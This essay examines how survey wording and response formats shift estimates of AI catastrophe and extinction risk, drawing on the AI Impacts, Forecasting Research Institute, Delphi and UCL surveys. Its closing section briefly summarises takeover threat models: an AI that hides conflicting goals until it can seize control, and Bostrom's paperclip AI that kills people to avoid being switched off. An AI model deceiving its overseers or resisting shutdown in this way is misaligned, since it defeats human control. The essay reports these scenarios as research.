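Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of these experiments with 603 Americans. The results mostly held up, but the effects were weaker. One of the probability questions gave no consistent support, and neither did an experiment in which people chose whether to take a bet. The evidence for partition dependence is therefore better than the evidence from the ease-of-recall experiments, but the size of the effect varies from question to question.

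People seem to divide belief much as they divide other things. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice*, describe a similar tendency towards even division when people allocate money among investments. Financial incentives do not remove partition dependence. *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* (2013) reports clear evidence of it in two market experiments, one of which ran for several weeks and covered basketball and World Cup football. The researchers also examined 6.3 million horse race starts. According to Caltech, bettors thought that long shots had better odds when fewer horses were running. A long shot's chances may really be better in a small field, and each of the other results might also have its own explanation, but the paper argues that no single alternative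 explains all of them.

*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* found that the categories had less influence on people who knew more about the subject, but still affected leading experts in decision analysis. Letting people express their uncertainty as a range does not help. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that lower and upper probabilities also depend on the categories.

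The AI Impacts survey allows a rough guess at w for AI researchers, who gave extinction or permanent disempowerment a mean of 16.2% when asked directly, but gave "extremely bad" outcomes 9% when they divided 100% among five. The direct question has two possible answers, yes and no, so its equal share is 50%, while the equal share of five outcomes is 20%. If w and p are the same in both cases,

16.2% = w × 50% + (1 − w)p

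9% = w × 20% + (1 − w)p

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 7.2% = w × 30%, so w = 0.24 and p is about 5.5%. This assumes that both questions asked about equally bad futures and that only the number of categories caused the gap. The wordings differed too much to be sure of that, so the calculation shows only that a modest pull would be enough to produce the gap.

### Twenty-four risks and five levels of harm

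In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, experts made this kind of division by spreading 100 points over five levels of harm. The experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of the 272 completed all three rounds. They judged harm over the next five years under "business as usual", in which organisations and governments take no additional measures against AI risks, and under "pragmatic", cost-effective measures. The number of experts with relevant knowledge of a risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

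A detailed guide defined the levels for ten areas of harm, from physical injury to the loss of privacy. For deaths and money, the definitions were:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
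| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | Over $100 billion |

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that a loss of $50 billion fits none of the levels on this scale. They decided against adding a sixth level to close the gap because the small gain in precision would not justify the extra burden on respondents.

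Under business as usual, the experts' average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or designing weapons. With pragmatic measures, only five risks stayed above 10%, but all 24 were at 5% or more.

The highest averages are close to 20%, which is what each level would get if experts divided the points evenly among the five levels, so part of their apparent alarm may come from the question's format. Nobody has tested this hypothesis by changing the number of levels, and every expert used the same five.

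The published results show that the pull toward the equal share cannot have been very strong. With w = 0.5, every average would be at least 10%, half of the equal share. Yet with pragmatic measures, the experts gave only 7% to catastrophe from competitive dynamics, the risk that rivals in a race release unsafe systems. Even if they would have answered zero based on their evidence alone, an answer of 7% means that w was at most 7/20, or 0.35. This limit strictly applies only to that risk and scenario, but the same experts answered both scenarios on the same form.

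Rearranging the model gives the probability that would lie behind each published figure:

p = (P − w/5) / (1 − w)

The table applies this to the five risks with the highest expected severity and to a risk that just reaches 10%. It uses the rough value from the AI Impacts survey and the upper limit of 0.35.

| Risk, business as usual | Published average | p if w = 0.24 | p if w = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
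| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 22.0% | 22.3% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 21.3% | 21.5% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 17.4% | 16.9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 15.5% | 14.8% |
| False information | 12.8% | 10.5% | 8.9% |
| A risk at the 10% line | 10.0% | 6.8% | 4.6% |

The correction hardly changes the highest figures, and raises those above 20%, because the hypothesized bias pulls answers towards an equal share of 20% from both above and below. The correction matters much more for risks near the 10% line, where it could remove a third to a half of the probability. If the hypothesis is correct, the count of 18 risks is therefore less reliable than the experts' view of the most dangerous ones. The averages are also statistically imprecise. For false information, for example, the 95% interval runs from 8.9% to 18.1%.

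Other evidence suggests that many experts were not simply dividing the points evenly. Their average for dangerous capabilities fell by about 10 points when they assumed pragmatic measures, whereas someone who always divided the points evenly would have given 20% both times. One expert explained in writing why discrimination by AI deserved 70 points for substantial harm and 30 for severe harm, which left none for catastrophe. The individual data are public, so researchers can count how many people gave every level 20 points, but that count would identify only the extreme cases and would miss a person with a w of 0.24.

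The experts rated only risks they knew about, which should have made their estimates less sensitive to how the risks were presented. But an expert can know how AI systems deceive people without knowing how often deception will lead to a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks without precedents.

Experts in the Delphi study filled in the same form for one risk after another, which may have led them to carry earlier answers over to later ones. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, studied probabilities that experts give online or in a workbook instead of in an interview. In their model, an answer mixes the expert's real belief with an equal split among the options and with answers to earlier questions. An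 expert who has just given 20% to catastrophe from cyberattacks may start from that figure when she comes to fraud. If this happened, it would have made the 24 risks look more alike than the experts believed they were.

Saeri and colleagues defend their design by arguing that spreading points lets experts express uncertainty that a single choice would hide. They describe 10% as a convenient reference level rather than an objective threshold, and warn that small changes to the definitions could move individual risks across it. They also consider the averages broadly consistent with estimates on forecasting platforms, to within a factor of ten. That agreement is too loose to show whether the form distorted the answers, because the largest correction in the table is only about a factor of two.

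MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's public summary, puts more emphasis on the 10% threshold. Its first takeaway is that 18 of 24 risks reach 10%, and it adds that such a probability would be "intolerable" under most established risk management frameworks. If a 10% probability triggers regulation, it matters whether an expert believed the probability was 10% or 5%.

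The 18 figures don't determine the chance of at least one catastrophe, because that depends on how the risks are related. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance of becoming catastrophic within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If every smaller risk became catastrophic only when the largest did, it would be 21.5%. The experts' separate answers are compatible with anything in between. Saeri and colleagues did not assess this combined probability, and they warn against inferring a high one because catastrophes are likely to be correlated. The categories also overlap, so a single attack with a virus designed by AI could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

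### All tasks and all occupations

The 69-year gap between the AI Impacts forecasts for all tasks (50% by 2047) and all occupations (50% by 2116) may be an example of a list lowering a forecast. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 1,714 researchers answered the question about tasks and 774 the one about occupations. Both groups had to judge feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

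Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable. So they had just thought about the cases most likely to delay full automation. In support theory's terms, the questionnaire had unpacked the ways full automation could fail to happen, which should make full automation seem further off. The question about "every task" covers surgery too, but its wording didn't prompt researchers to think of it.

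The gap exceeded 60 years in the surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of one sample. But unpacking is only one possible cause. Researchers may think of an occupation as more than a set of tasks, and only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. AI Impacts could separate these explanations by giving both groups that instruction and asking half of the occupation group about all occupations before the listed jobs. If that half's answers were still decades away from the answers about tasks, the list of jobs could not be the main reason for the gap.

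### Varying the categories

An obvious remedy for partition dependence is to ask the same question with several sets of categories and average the answers. In *Assessing dependence*, Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000) had people use different methods to judge how strongly two quantities were correlated, and found that averaging one person's estimates could make them more accurate. However, they averaged across methods rather than sets of categories, and their result is little evidence about very small probabilities.

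For rare events, simple averaging may not help. The expert who believed the chance was 2% gave 11% with five levels and 17.7% with six. The average is over 14%, which is further from her belief than her first answer. Averaging cancels errors only if some sets of categories raise the answer and others lower it. A single catastrophic category's equal share would fall below 2% only if there were more than 50 categories.

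The two answers are more useful for measuring the pull toward the equal share. Splitting the top level raised the equal share by 13.3 points and her answer by 6.7 points, so w = 6.7/13.3, or 0.5. This means that 10 points of her first answer, 11%, came from the equal share. The remaining point is half of her belief, so her belief is 2%. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* proposes a correction based on its own model and presents what it calls preliminary evidence that the method works. Prava and colleagues also use a model to estimate and correct the distortions in experts' answers.

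These corrections depend on the model being right, and when the belief is small, a small error in w can change the result a lot. If researchers set w to 0.45 instead of 0.5 for this expert, they would infer a belief of 3.6% instead of 2%. A future Delphi study could estimate w by randomly giving experts either five or six levels. But if w is 0.24, splitting the top level should raise the average by only 3.2 points, and the answers about dangerous capabilities varied so much that detecting a difference of that size for one risk would take roughly 1,000 experts in each group. Pooling the answers for all 24 risks would reduce that number, and so would comparing scales that differ more, such as three levels and ten.

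## How the response format changes the number

Splitting one level of a response scale in two might move an expert's answer from 11% to 18%. In one case, changing the format of the number and showing people examples first changed the public's median answer by a factor of 750,000.

### Five per cent or one in 15 million

Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates recruited through Prolific. When asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The 5% fell between the medians of the tournament's superforecasters (1%) and experts (6%), which the institute published in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, wondered at first whether it had learned anything by asking the specialists, according to *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters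 and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

The institute then surveyed the same sample again using a different response format. Participants first read ten examples of events with their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of each catastrophe. The median estimate was now 1 in 15 million for extinction by 2100 and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

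The first estimate fell from 1 in 20 to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. In a world of eight billion people, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, and a chance of 1 in 15 million means about 530. AI's share of the total changed much less. Dividing one median by the other gives 40% in the first survey and 50% in the second, so participants may have had a fairly stable view of how AI compares with other dangers but very little idea of what probability to give it.

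The lower figure is probably too low. It covers every cause of extinction, and the philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *The Precipice* that the existential risk from asteroids and comets alone is about one in a million per century. The 5% could still be far too high.

### Separating the odds from the examples

Unlike the first form, the second asked for odds and showed participants very unlikely events. Participants had also answered once before, and some may have taken the new request as a hint that their first answers were wrong.

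To separate these influences, researchers could randomly assign people to four groups and ask each person only once. Two groups would answer in percentages and two in odds. In each pair, only one group would see the examples, written in the same format as its answers. The medians in this table are invented to show how the comparison would work.

| | No examples | Unlikely events as examples |
|---|---|---|
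| Percentage | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Odds | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 15 million |

The examples alone lowered the estimate by a factor of 1,000, and the odds format alone lowered it by a factor of 100. If neither changed the effect of the other, the two together would have lowered it by a factor of 100,000. They actually lowered it by a factor of 750,000, which is 7.5 times that.

A reader of the institute's announcement suggested a similar test. One group would see the lightning and president examples as percentages (0.0003% and 0.00001%). Another would see odds for more ordinary events, such as rolling a five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). This would test the two explanations against each other, but it would not measure how they combine.

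The institute tested part of this by removing the least likely examples and asking again. Several participants chose the lowest remaining number. Rodriguez and Harris report Karger's view that these participants may be badly calibrated, or may just be trying to communicate that they think the risk is very low. If they mean only "less likely than anything on your list", their answer depends on the list, and it would be a mistake to put it into a cost-benefit analysis.

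Medians can differ enormously even when both surveys ask for percentages. Spencer Greenberg's two surveys had medians of 1% and 0.00001%. According to *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, one offered 1% as its lowest option and the other let people type a percentage, so the lower median must come from the second. The comparison is imperfect because the respondents were not one sample split at random. Typing also doesn't guarantee tiny numbers, since people in the 2018 survey entered their own percentages and their median for 100 years was 5%.

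### Why a small chance can become 5%

Anchoring is people's tendency to give answers close to a number they already have in mind. Most percentages in everyday life lie between 1 and 99, so a person who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely may pick a number near the bottom of that range. Karger's example is Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who was asked on a podcast for the chance that AI would cause human extinction. Khan wanted to be optimistic and suggested about 15%. However, people mostly see odds used for lotteries and freak accidents, where "1 in a million" is an ordinary way to say "very unlikely" and "1 in 20" sounds alarmingly high.

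Rounding can add to this. Someone who believes the chance is 1 in 10,000 and answers in whole percentages must choose between 0% and 1%. If half of such people choose each, their mean answer is 0.5%, which is 50 times what they believe. According to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, between five and ten tournament participants answered exactly zero on each of four extinction questions, and most of them were superforecasters. They may have thought extinction impossible or rounded down. But rounding alone cannot explain a median of 5%, because it would turn a tiny probability into 0% or 1%.

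Anchoring on ordinary percentages does not fully explain the answers either. In the institute's first public survey, the median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2030 was 0.001%, so at least half of the participants were able to give a very small percentage when the deadline was close. Perhaps they felt that the near future was safe enough to justify an extreme number, but did not feel that way about 2100.

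Research on how people read odds may also help to explain the drop. *1-in-X bias*, which covers five experiments with 975 people, found that people judge a health risk to be larger when it is written as "1 in 12" than as the equivalent "3 in 36". Pighin (2023) describes a study in which more people said they would cancel a trip when their chance of catching a disease was "1 in 13" than when it was "10 in 130". If the 1-in-X form makes a risk seem larger, a person choosing a number in that form would have to pick a larger X, and so a lower probability, to express the same mild worry. These experiments compared two kinds of ratio at fairly high probabilities, so they cannot show how much of the 750,000-fold drop comes from this effect.

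Some people also use 50% to mean "I don't know", which affects the mean much more than the median. The mean answer to the broadest extinction question in the 2023 AI Impacts survey of researchers was 16.2%. If 15% of respondents had typed 50% because they had no idea, their answers would account for 7.5 points of that mean, and the other respondents would have averaged about 10%. This habit may be less common with odds, because an empty space after "1 in" does not suggest a middle value. Surveys could offer "don't know" as a separate answer, though some people would then choose it to avoid a difficult question.

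### Are experts affected too?

An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected the effect to be weaker in the tournament. Most of the experts already had considered views on the risks, which the response format was less likely to change. Superforecasters are more used to probabilities than the public, so a switch from percentages to odds should mislead them less. The employee also said the size of the public's shift had surprised the institute's staff.

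A critic agreed about the direction of the effect but replied that it could be weaker and still enormous. If answering in odds lowered the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by 10,000, the superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI by 2100 would fall from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000, and the experts' from 3% to about 1 in 330,000. The experts' median would then be slightly lower than the superforecasters', instead of about eight times as high.

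When answering in percentages, the median superforecaster gave extinction caused by AI by 2030 a chance of only 0.0001%, so superforecasters evidently do not treat 1% as a floor. It is less clear that most AI researchers have considered views. AI Impacts reports that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median as everyone else, 5%, for extinction or similar disempowerment. AI Impacts cites this as evidence that the result did not come from worried researchers taking part more often. The college graduates also gave a median of 5% for extinction from all causes. These matching answers would be expected if 5% is a popular way to write "unlikely but serious", although researchers could also have reached it by thinking about the risk.

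Only an experiment can settle this. In September 2024, Karger said the institute had not yet tried the odds form on experts or superforecasters. The institute was running a large study of low-probability forecasting, led by Pavel Atanasov, in which some methods had produced more accurate answers than others, but only a few hundred people had taken part so far. In November 2025, a researcher who helped write the institute's report on its expert panel said the panel would include tests of framing. Neither project appears to have published results on how the odds form affects experts' estimates of extinction.

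### Asking for a date or a probability

Experts' forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone also depend on the format. In a fixed-year question, respondents estimate the probability that the milestone will arrive within a given number of years. In a fixed-probability question, they estimate the year when that probability will reach a given level, such as 50%. Both formats measure the same curve, which shows how the probability rises over time, so the answers should agree.

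In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, researchers' forecasts depended on how the question was asked. Those asked when high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing gave a median of 40 years. Those asked for its chance of existing within 40 years gave a median of 30%. With a constant hazard, a 30% chance over 40 years reaches 50% only after about 78 years, so the choice of question format nearly doubled the forecast.

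One possible reason is that asking for the year when the chance reaches 50% implies that it will reach 50%. Someone who doubts that may still name a year, whereas a fixed-year question lets them express the doubt as a low percentage. AI Impacts has kept both forms in later surveys and gives each respondent the same form throughout, to avoid confusion. Combining the two groups' answers produces a figure between them but doesn't show which group is more accurate. Researchers could test the groups' accuracy on milestones that AI has since reached.

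All three of the survey's main questions about extinction ask for a probability. A fixed-probability version would ask when the chance of extinction will reach, say, 5%. It would need a "never" option so that people who think the total risk is 1% aren't pushed to name a date.

### A percentage of people, reported as a probability

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute mistook a predicted share of panelists for a probability. It gave its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each description as the best match at the end of that year. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, and the institute reported that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

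In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard objected that a predicted share of votes is different from a probability. An election model that predicts a candidate will get 55% of the vote may give that candidate a 90% chance of winning. By early December 2025 the institute had corrected its report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

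The relation between the two numbers depends on how well the expert thinks the panel will judge. Let p be the expert's probability of rapid progress. If progress is rapid, she expects a share a of the panel to recognise it, and if it isn't, she expects a share b to choose "rapid" anyway. The average share she should expect is

s = ap + b(1 − p)

In an example adapted from titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a = 90%, b = 20% and p = 23%. The expected share is then 36%, well above the respondent's own probability, p. If the reported share is 23% instead, the same a and b imply that p is only about 4%. With that reported share and b = 10%, p is about 16%.

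Her best answer also depends on how the institute scores it. titotal reports that the institute penalizes the square of the error, in which case she should answer 36%. If it penalized the size of the error instead, she should answer 20%, because that is the share she expects in the more likely case. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster on the panel later admitted misreading it.

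The institute asks about the panel because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but it can count the panellists' votes and reward those who predicted them. Karger also argued that the error had no large effect on the report's main findings, and titotal accepts that it does not invalidate the rest of the report. Titotal proposes asking each expert directly for their own probability and adding a separate question about the panel, which the institute can score. That seems right, since the institute cannot learn from a single answer both what an expert believes and how far she trusts her colleagues.

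The distinction also matters for estimates of catastrophe. In 2026 the median expert put the chance of AI killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Combining these estimates requires a probability for each scenario. If we leave out moderate progress for simplicity, a 23% chance of rapid progress gives a combined estimate of 3.8%, while a 4% chance gives 2.3%.

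### Better scales and comparisons

Reference events can improve an estimate as well as distort it. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger asked Rodriguez to estimate the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that lightning kills about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, and Karger gave the true figure as around 1 in 50,000. Karger stressed that nobody yet knows whether such information helps on average. The lightning example raised her estimate, but it was also in the list that lowered estimates of extinction, so reference events can push estimates in either direction.

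A balanced list would cover the range evenly, perhaps with one event for each factor of ten. Researchers would still have to choose the lowest probability on the list, and people who pick the lowest number available would give a lower answer if the list went lower. Giving different groups lists with different lowest values would show how many people do this. The risks listed should also cover a similar period to the forecast. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues put an American's yearly risk of dying in a flood at 1 in 8 million, which adds up to about 1 in 100,000 over 78 years. Someone who compared extinction by 2100 with the yearly figure could be wrong by a factor of almost 80.

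Odds are also hard to compare. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers may think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. It suggests frequencies may be clearer than percentages for chances below 1%, and using the same denominator avoids the confusion. With a denominator of one billion, the public's two answers become 50 million and 67. This advice comes from research on people who read probabilities and may not make people who estimate them more accurate.

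A logarithmic scale gives each factor of ten the same amount of space, so 1 in 10,000 is as far from 1 in 1,000 as 1 in 10 is from certainty. This removes the crowding at the bottom of a percentage scale but creates a new midpoint. On a scale from 1 in 100 million to certainty, the middle is 1 in 10,000. If researchers extend the lower end to 1 in a trillion, the middle moves to 1 in a million, and people who choose it because they have no idea will appear 100 times less worried. The case for this scale rests mainly on arithmetic, so researchers should vary its ends before relying on it.

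Comparing two events may be easier than choosing a number. A researcher could ask whether extinction caused by AI by 2100 is more or less likely than a 1 in 10,000 event, then use the answer to choose the next comparison. On a scale that covers eight factors of ten, three questions would narrow the answer to a single factor of ten. The first comparison could act as an anchor, so different people should start from different events. Researchers can test this method on events whose frequencies are known. Karger proposes asking people about deaths from lightning or falling fridges in several ways and checking which way gives the most accurate answers. A harder test would ask about the chance of dying from lightning in 50 years' time, because past data help but technology may change the answer. A method that works for lightning may still not work for extinction.

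A website could also restate each answer in other terms and let people revise it before submitting. Someone who typed 5% would see "1 in 20", and someone who typed 1 in 15 million would see that she had rated extinction as 50 times less likely than her own death by lightning. Researchers should keep both the original and revised answers, because the restatement can also act as an anchor.

When formats still disagree, averaging their results does not help much. The ordinary average of 5% and 1 in 15 million is about 2.5%, but the geometric mean, which averages orders of magnitude, is about 1 in 17,000. Publishing both answers, with the exact wording and any examples participants saw, is more informative.

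## Which AI scenarios experts think of, and which they may miss

When AI researchers give extinction a 5% chance, they are judging a danger that someone else named. To find out what worries researchers when nobody suggests an answer, a team at University College London (UCL) surveyed 4,260 researchers who had recently published AI papers (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). In June and July 2024, the team asked them, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 wrote an answer. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, placing each in up to three. The table gives a selection.

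| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control (whether AI does what people want) | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

About 126 people named existential risk. That figure depends on how the team defined its categories, because someone who fears losing control of AI may have extinction in mind without saying so. Existential risk, alignment and disempowerment together cover between 4.0% and 8.4% of the answers, depending on how much the three categories overlap. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges that it involved subjective judgment. Karanam adds in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few people who wrote about misuse said what kind they meant. One may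 have pictured an engineered virus and another a student cheating in an exam, so the largest categories could include some unidentified catastrophic scenarios.

### Why 3% and 5% are compatible

O'Donovan and colleagues present their result as a corrective to the prominence of existential risk in the media and in policy. The result is compatible with the median of 5% in the AI Impacts survey, because 3% is the share of researchers who named existential risk as their greatest worry, while 5% is an estimate of the probability of extinction. All researchers could give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about something else.

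Suppose a researcher is almost certain that AI will spread false information on a large scale, and gives extinction a 5% chance. If she ranked dangers by expected deaths alone, she would almost certainly name extinction as her greatest worry. If she names misinformation instead, something besides expected deaths is probably affecting her answer. She may worry most about what is likeliest or soonest, or about harms she could help prevent. She may also doubt her own 5% estimate, or neglect scope. The two surveys cannot show which of these reasons is common, because they used different samples.

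Respondents to the AI Impacts survey also worried about everyday harms when they saw them on a list. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that more than half thought six scenarios deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, including false information, authoritarian control of populations and worsening inequality. The same respondents gave a median probability of 5% or 10% for extinction or similar disempowerment.

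The UCL survey shows that people can leave a harm out of an unprompted answer and still expect it. When researchers selected the harms they expected from a list, the use of personal data without consent came second, after disinformation. In the open answers, only 4.0% mentioned privacy and 1.1% mentioned the data that companies use to train AI. Researchers evidently took the use of data seriously but seldom thought of it first, and the same may be true of extinction.

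Researchers' main worry varied with their beliefs about the technology. About half (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is inevitable. The survey did not define the term, which usually means AI that can match people at most mental work. Among those who agreed, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. People who expect only limited AI have little reason to fear that it will take over, so this gap may reflect what researchers expect more than what they can imagine.

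### Does the question plant the idea?

Critics of the AI Impacts survey say that asking about extinction makes people take it more seriously. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argues that the wording promotes the idea of an existential threat. The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven took part but later regretted it, because the questions did not say how AI would cause extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their views are.

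Dietterich also says that AI Impacts told respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task. The question that asked respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes did include this assumption, but the three questions with medians of 5% and 10% did not. Van Erven's objection is fair, but naming a mechanism might not lower the estimates, since the one version that gave a cause, human inability to control AI, had the highest mean of the three.

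Katja Grace, who leads the survey, told Scientific American that people need to know whether most AI researchers take existential risk seriously, and that at least one survey should cover the question. In October 2025 AI Impacts published a longer defence. It had tested its questions by having people say aloud what they thought each one meant. On average, 96% of respondents who saw an ordinary question answered it, and 95% of those who began the survey reached the final page, so few can have left in protest at the extinction questions.

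The two teams also disagree about who ran the better survey. AI Impacts reports a response rate of 15% for its own survey and 4% for UCL's. O'Donovan and colleagues, who ran the UCL survey, put their rate at 7.6%. The two UCL figures differ because they count people at different stages. Of the 99,516 researchers invited, 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey, 5,318 (5.3%) finished it and 4,260 (4.3%) entered the final analysis. In the AI Impacts survey, 15% answered at least one question and 14% reached the last one. AI Impacts' rate is at least twice as high on any fair comparison, probably in part because it paid people $50 and sent many reminders, while UCL paid nothing.

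A higher response rate helps only if the people who reply resemble those who don't. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complains that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI ethics, and suspects that senior researchers with crowded inboxes seldom reply. AI Impacts found that researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond but gave higher median estimates for extinction or disempowerment, so a more balanced sample might have been more worried. It also found that women were less likely to respond and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad.

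These points do not address the complaint that the question plants the idea of extinction, since even respondents in a perfectly representative sample would have read the word. The question does make people think about something that many would not have raised themselves. That does not mean their estimates are too high, because someone who has never considered a danger has no better estimate of it than someone who has just read about it.

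The AI Impacts survey may allow a partial test of the critics' objection. Half of the respondents considered everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the questionnaire mentioned extinction even as an example. All respondents answered one of the main extinction questions near the end. If respondents were randomly assigned to these halves, researchers can compare the final estimates of the two groups. Higher estimates from those who saw extinction mentioned early would support the objection. Equal estimates would not rule it out, because both groups eventually read the same extinction question.

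AI Impacts also concedes that "extinction" and "disempowerment" may bring different causes to mind. A respondent who pictures killer robots and one who pictures a society in which people no longer decide anything important can both answer 5%. Their agreement would be a coincidence, since each has judged only part of the total risk.

### The Delphi panel's top concerns

When experts see a full list of dangers, their choices can show which ones stand out. In the Delphi study of 24 AI risks, Saeri and colleagues asked each expert to choose the three that worried them most over the next five years. If the experts had picked at random, about 12.5% (3/24) would have chosen each risk. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, which means nearly three-quarters of the panel left even the most popular choice out of their top three. Next were power centralisation (23.5%), deliberate disinformation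 (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6% each).

The experts' concerns partly matched judgments of severity. Weapons and power centralisation ranked near the top by both concern and severity, while overreliance on AI ranked 8th by concern but only 20th by severity. That gap may reflect salience, as Saeri and colleagues suspect, or it may exist only because different groups of experts produced the two rankings.

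Ranks can also exaggerate small differences. On the five-point severity scale, the five most severe risks had averages between 3.44 and 3.49. If the other risks were nearly as close together, a slight change in the ratings for overreliance could have moved it many places. A better comparison would use only the experts who rated the severity of overreliance and check how many of them also put it in their top three.

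The study warns that people may picture security disasters more readily than gradual social change. Even so, the experts who rated these risks thought gradual harms could become catastrophic. Assuming pragmatic safety measures, they gave environmental harm a 12% chance of doing so, the same as weapons and cyberattacks. Inequality and unemployment had 11%, as did power centralisation. If ease of imagining had strongly affected the estimates, gradual harms should have had low probabilities of catastrophe throughout.

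The scale may have helped them to do so. A loss of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic, and unemployment could cost that much without any dramatic event. The experts might have given much lower figures if a million deaths had been the only outcome that counted. The five-year deadline has the opposite effect, because a gradual process may need decades. An expert who thinks that AI will slowly push people out of political life by 2060 could reasonably give that process a low chance of becoming catastrophic by 2030. This answer would be correct, even though it would look like a failure to imagine the danger.

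### Sudden takeover, misuse and slow loss of influence

Most discussion of AI catastrophe concerns two scenarios, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). In one, people deliberately misuse AI, for example to design a biological weapon. In the other, an AI whose goals conflict with ours behaves well until it is strong enough to seize control, then acts suddenly. Philosophers have illustrated the second scenario with memorable examples. In Nick Bostrom's best-known example, an AI whose only aim is to make paperclips kills everyone so that nobody can switch it off.

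Kulveit and colleagues describe a third scenario that needs neither a malicious user nor a rebellious machine. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI does most of the work better and more cheaply, companies that keep human workers will lose out to those that do not. People will then earn less and have less influence over what the economy produces. A state that taxes AI profits instead of wages will also have less reason to listen to its citizens.

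These changes would reinforce one another. Companies that grew rich from AI could use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which would make it harder for voters to slow the process. People might remain comfortable for a long time, and economic growth could hide how little control they had left. In the worst version, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy until many could not afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could end in human extinction, and that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent it.

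In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" risk, in which one abrupt event ruins humanity, with "accumulative" risk. Under accumulative risk, smaller harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks and economic disruption gradually weaken society, until a shock that it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. Kulveit and colleagues describe a different slow route that requires no such shock, because people could lose their influence while everything appeared to work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) treats both accounts as part of a new class of gradual scenarios, in which AI keeps improving as people lose power.

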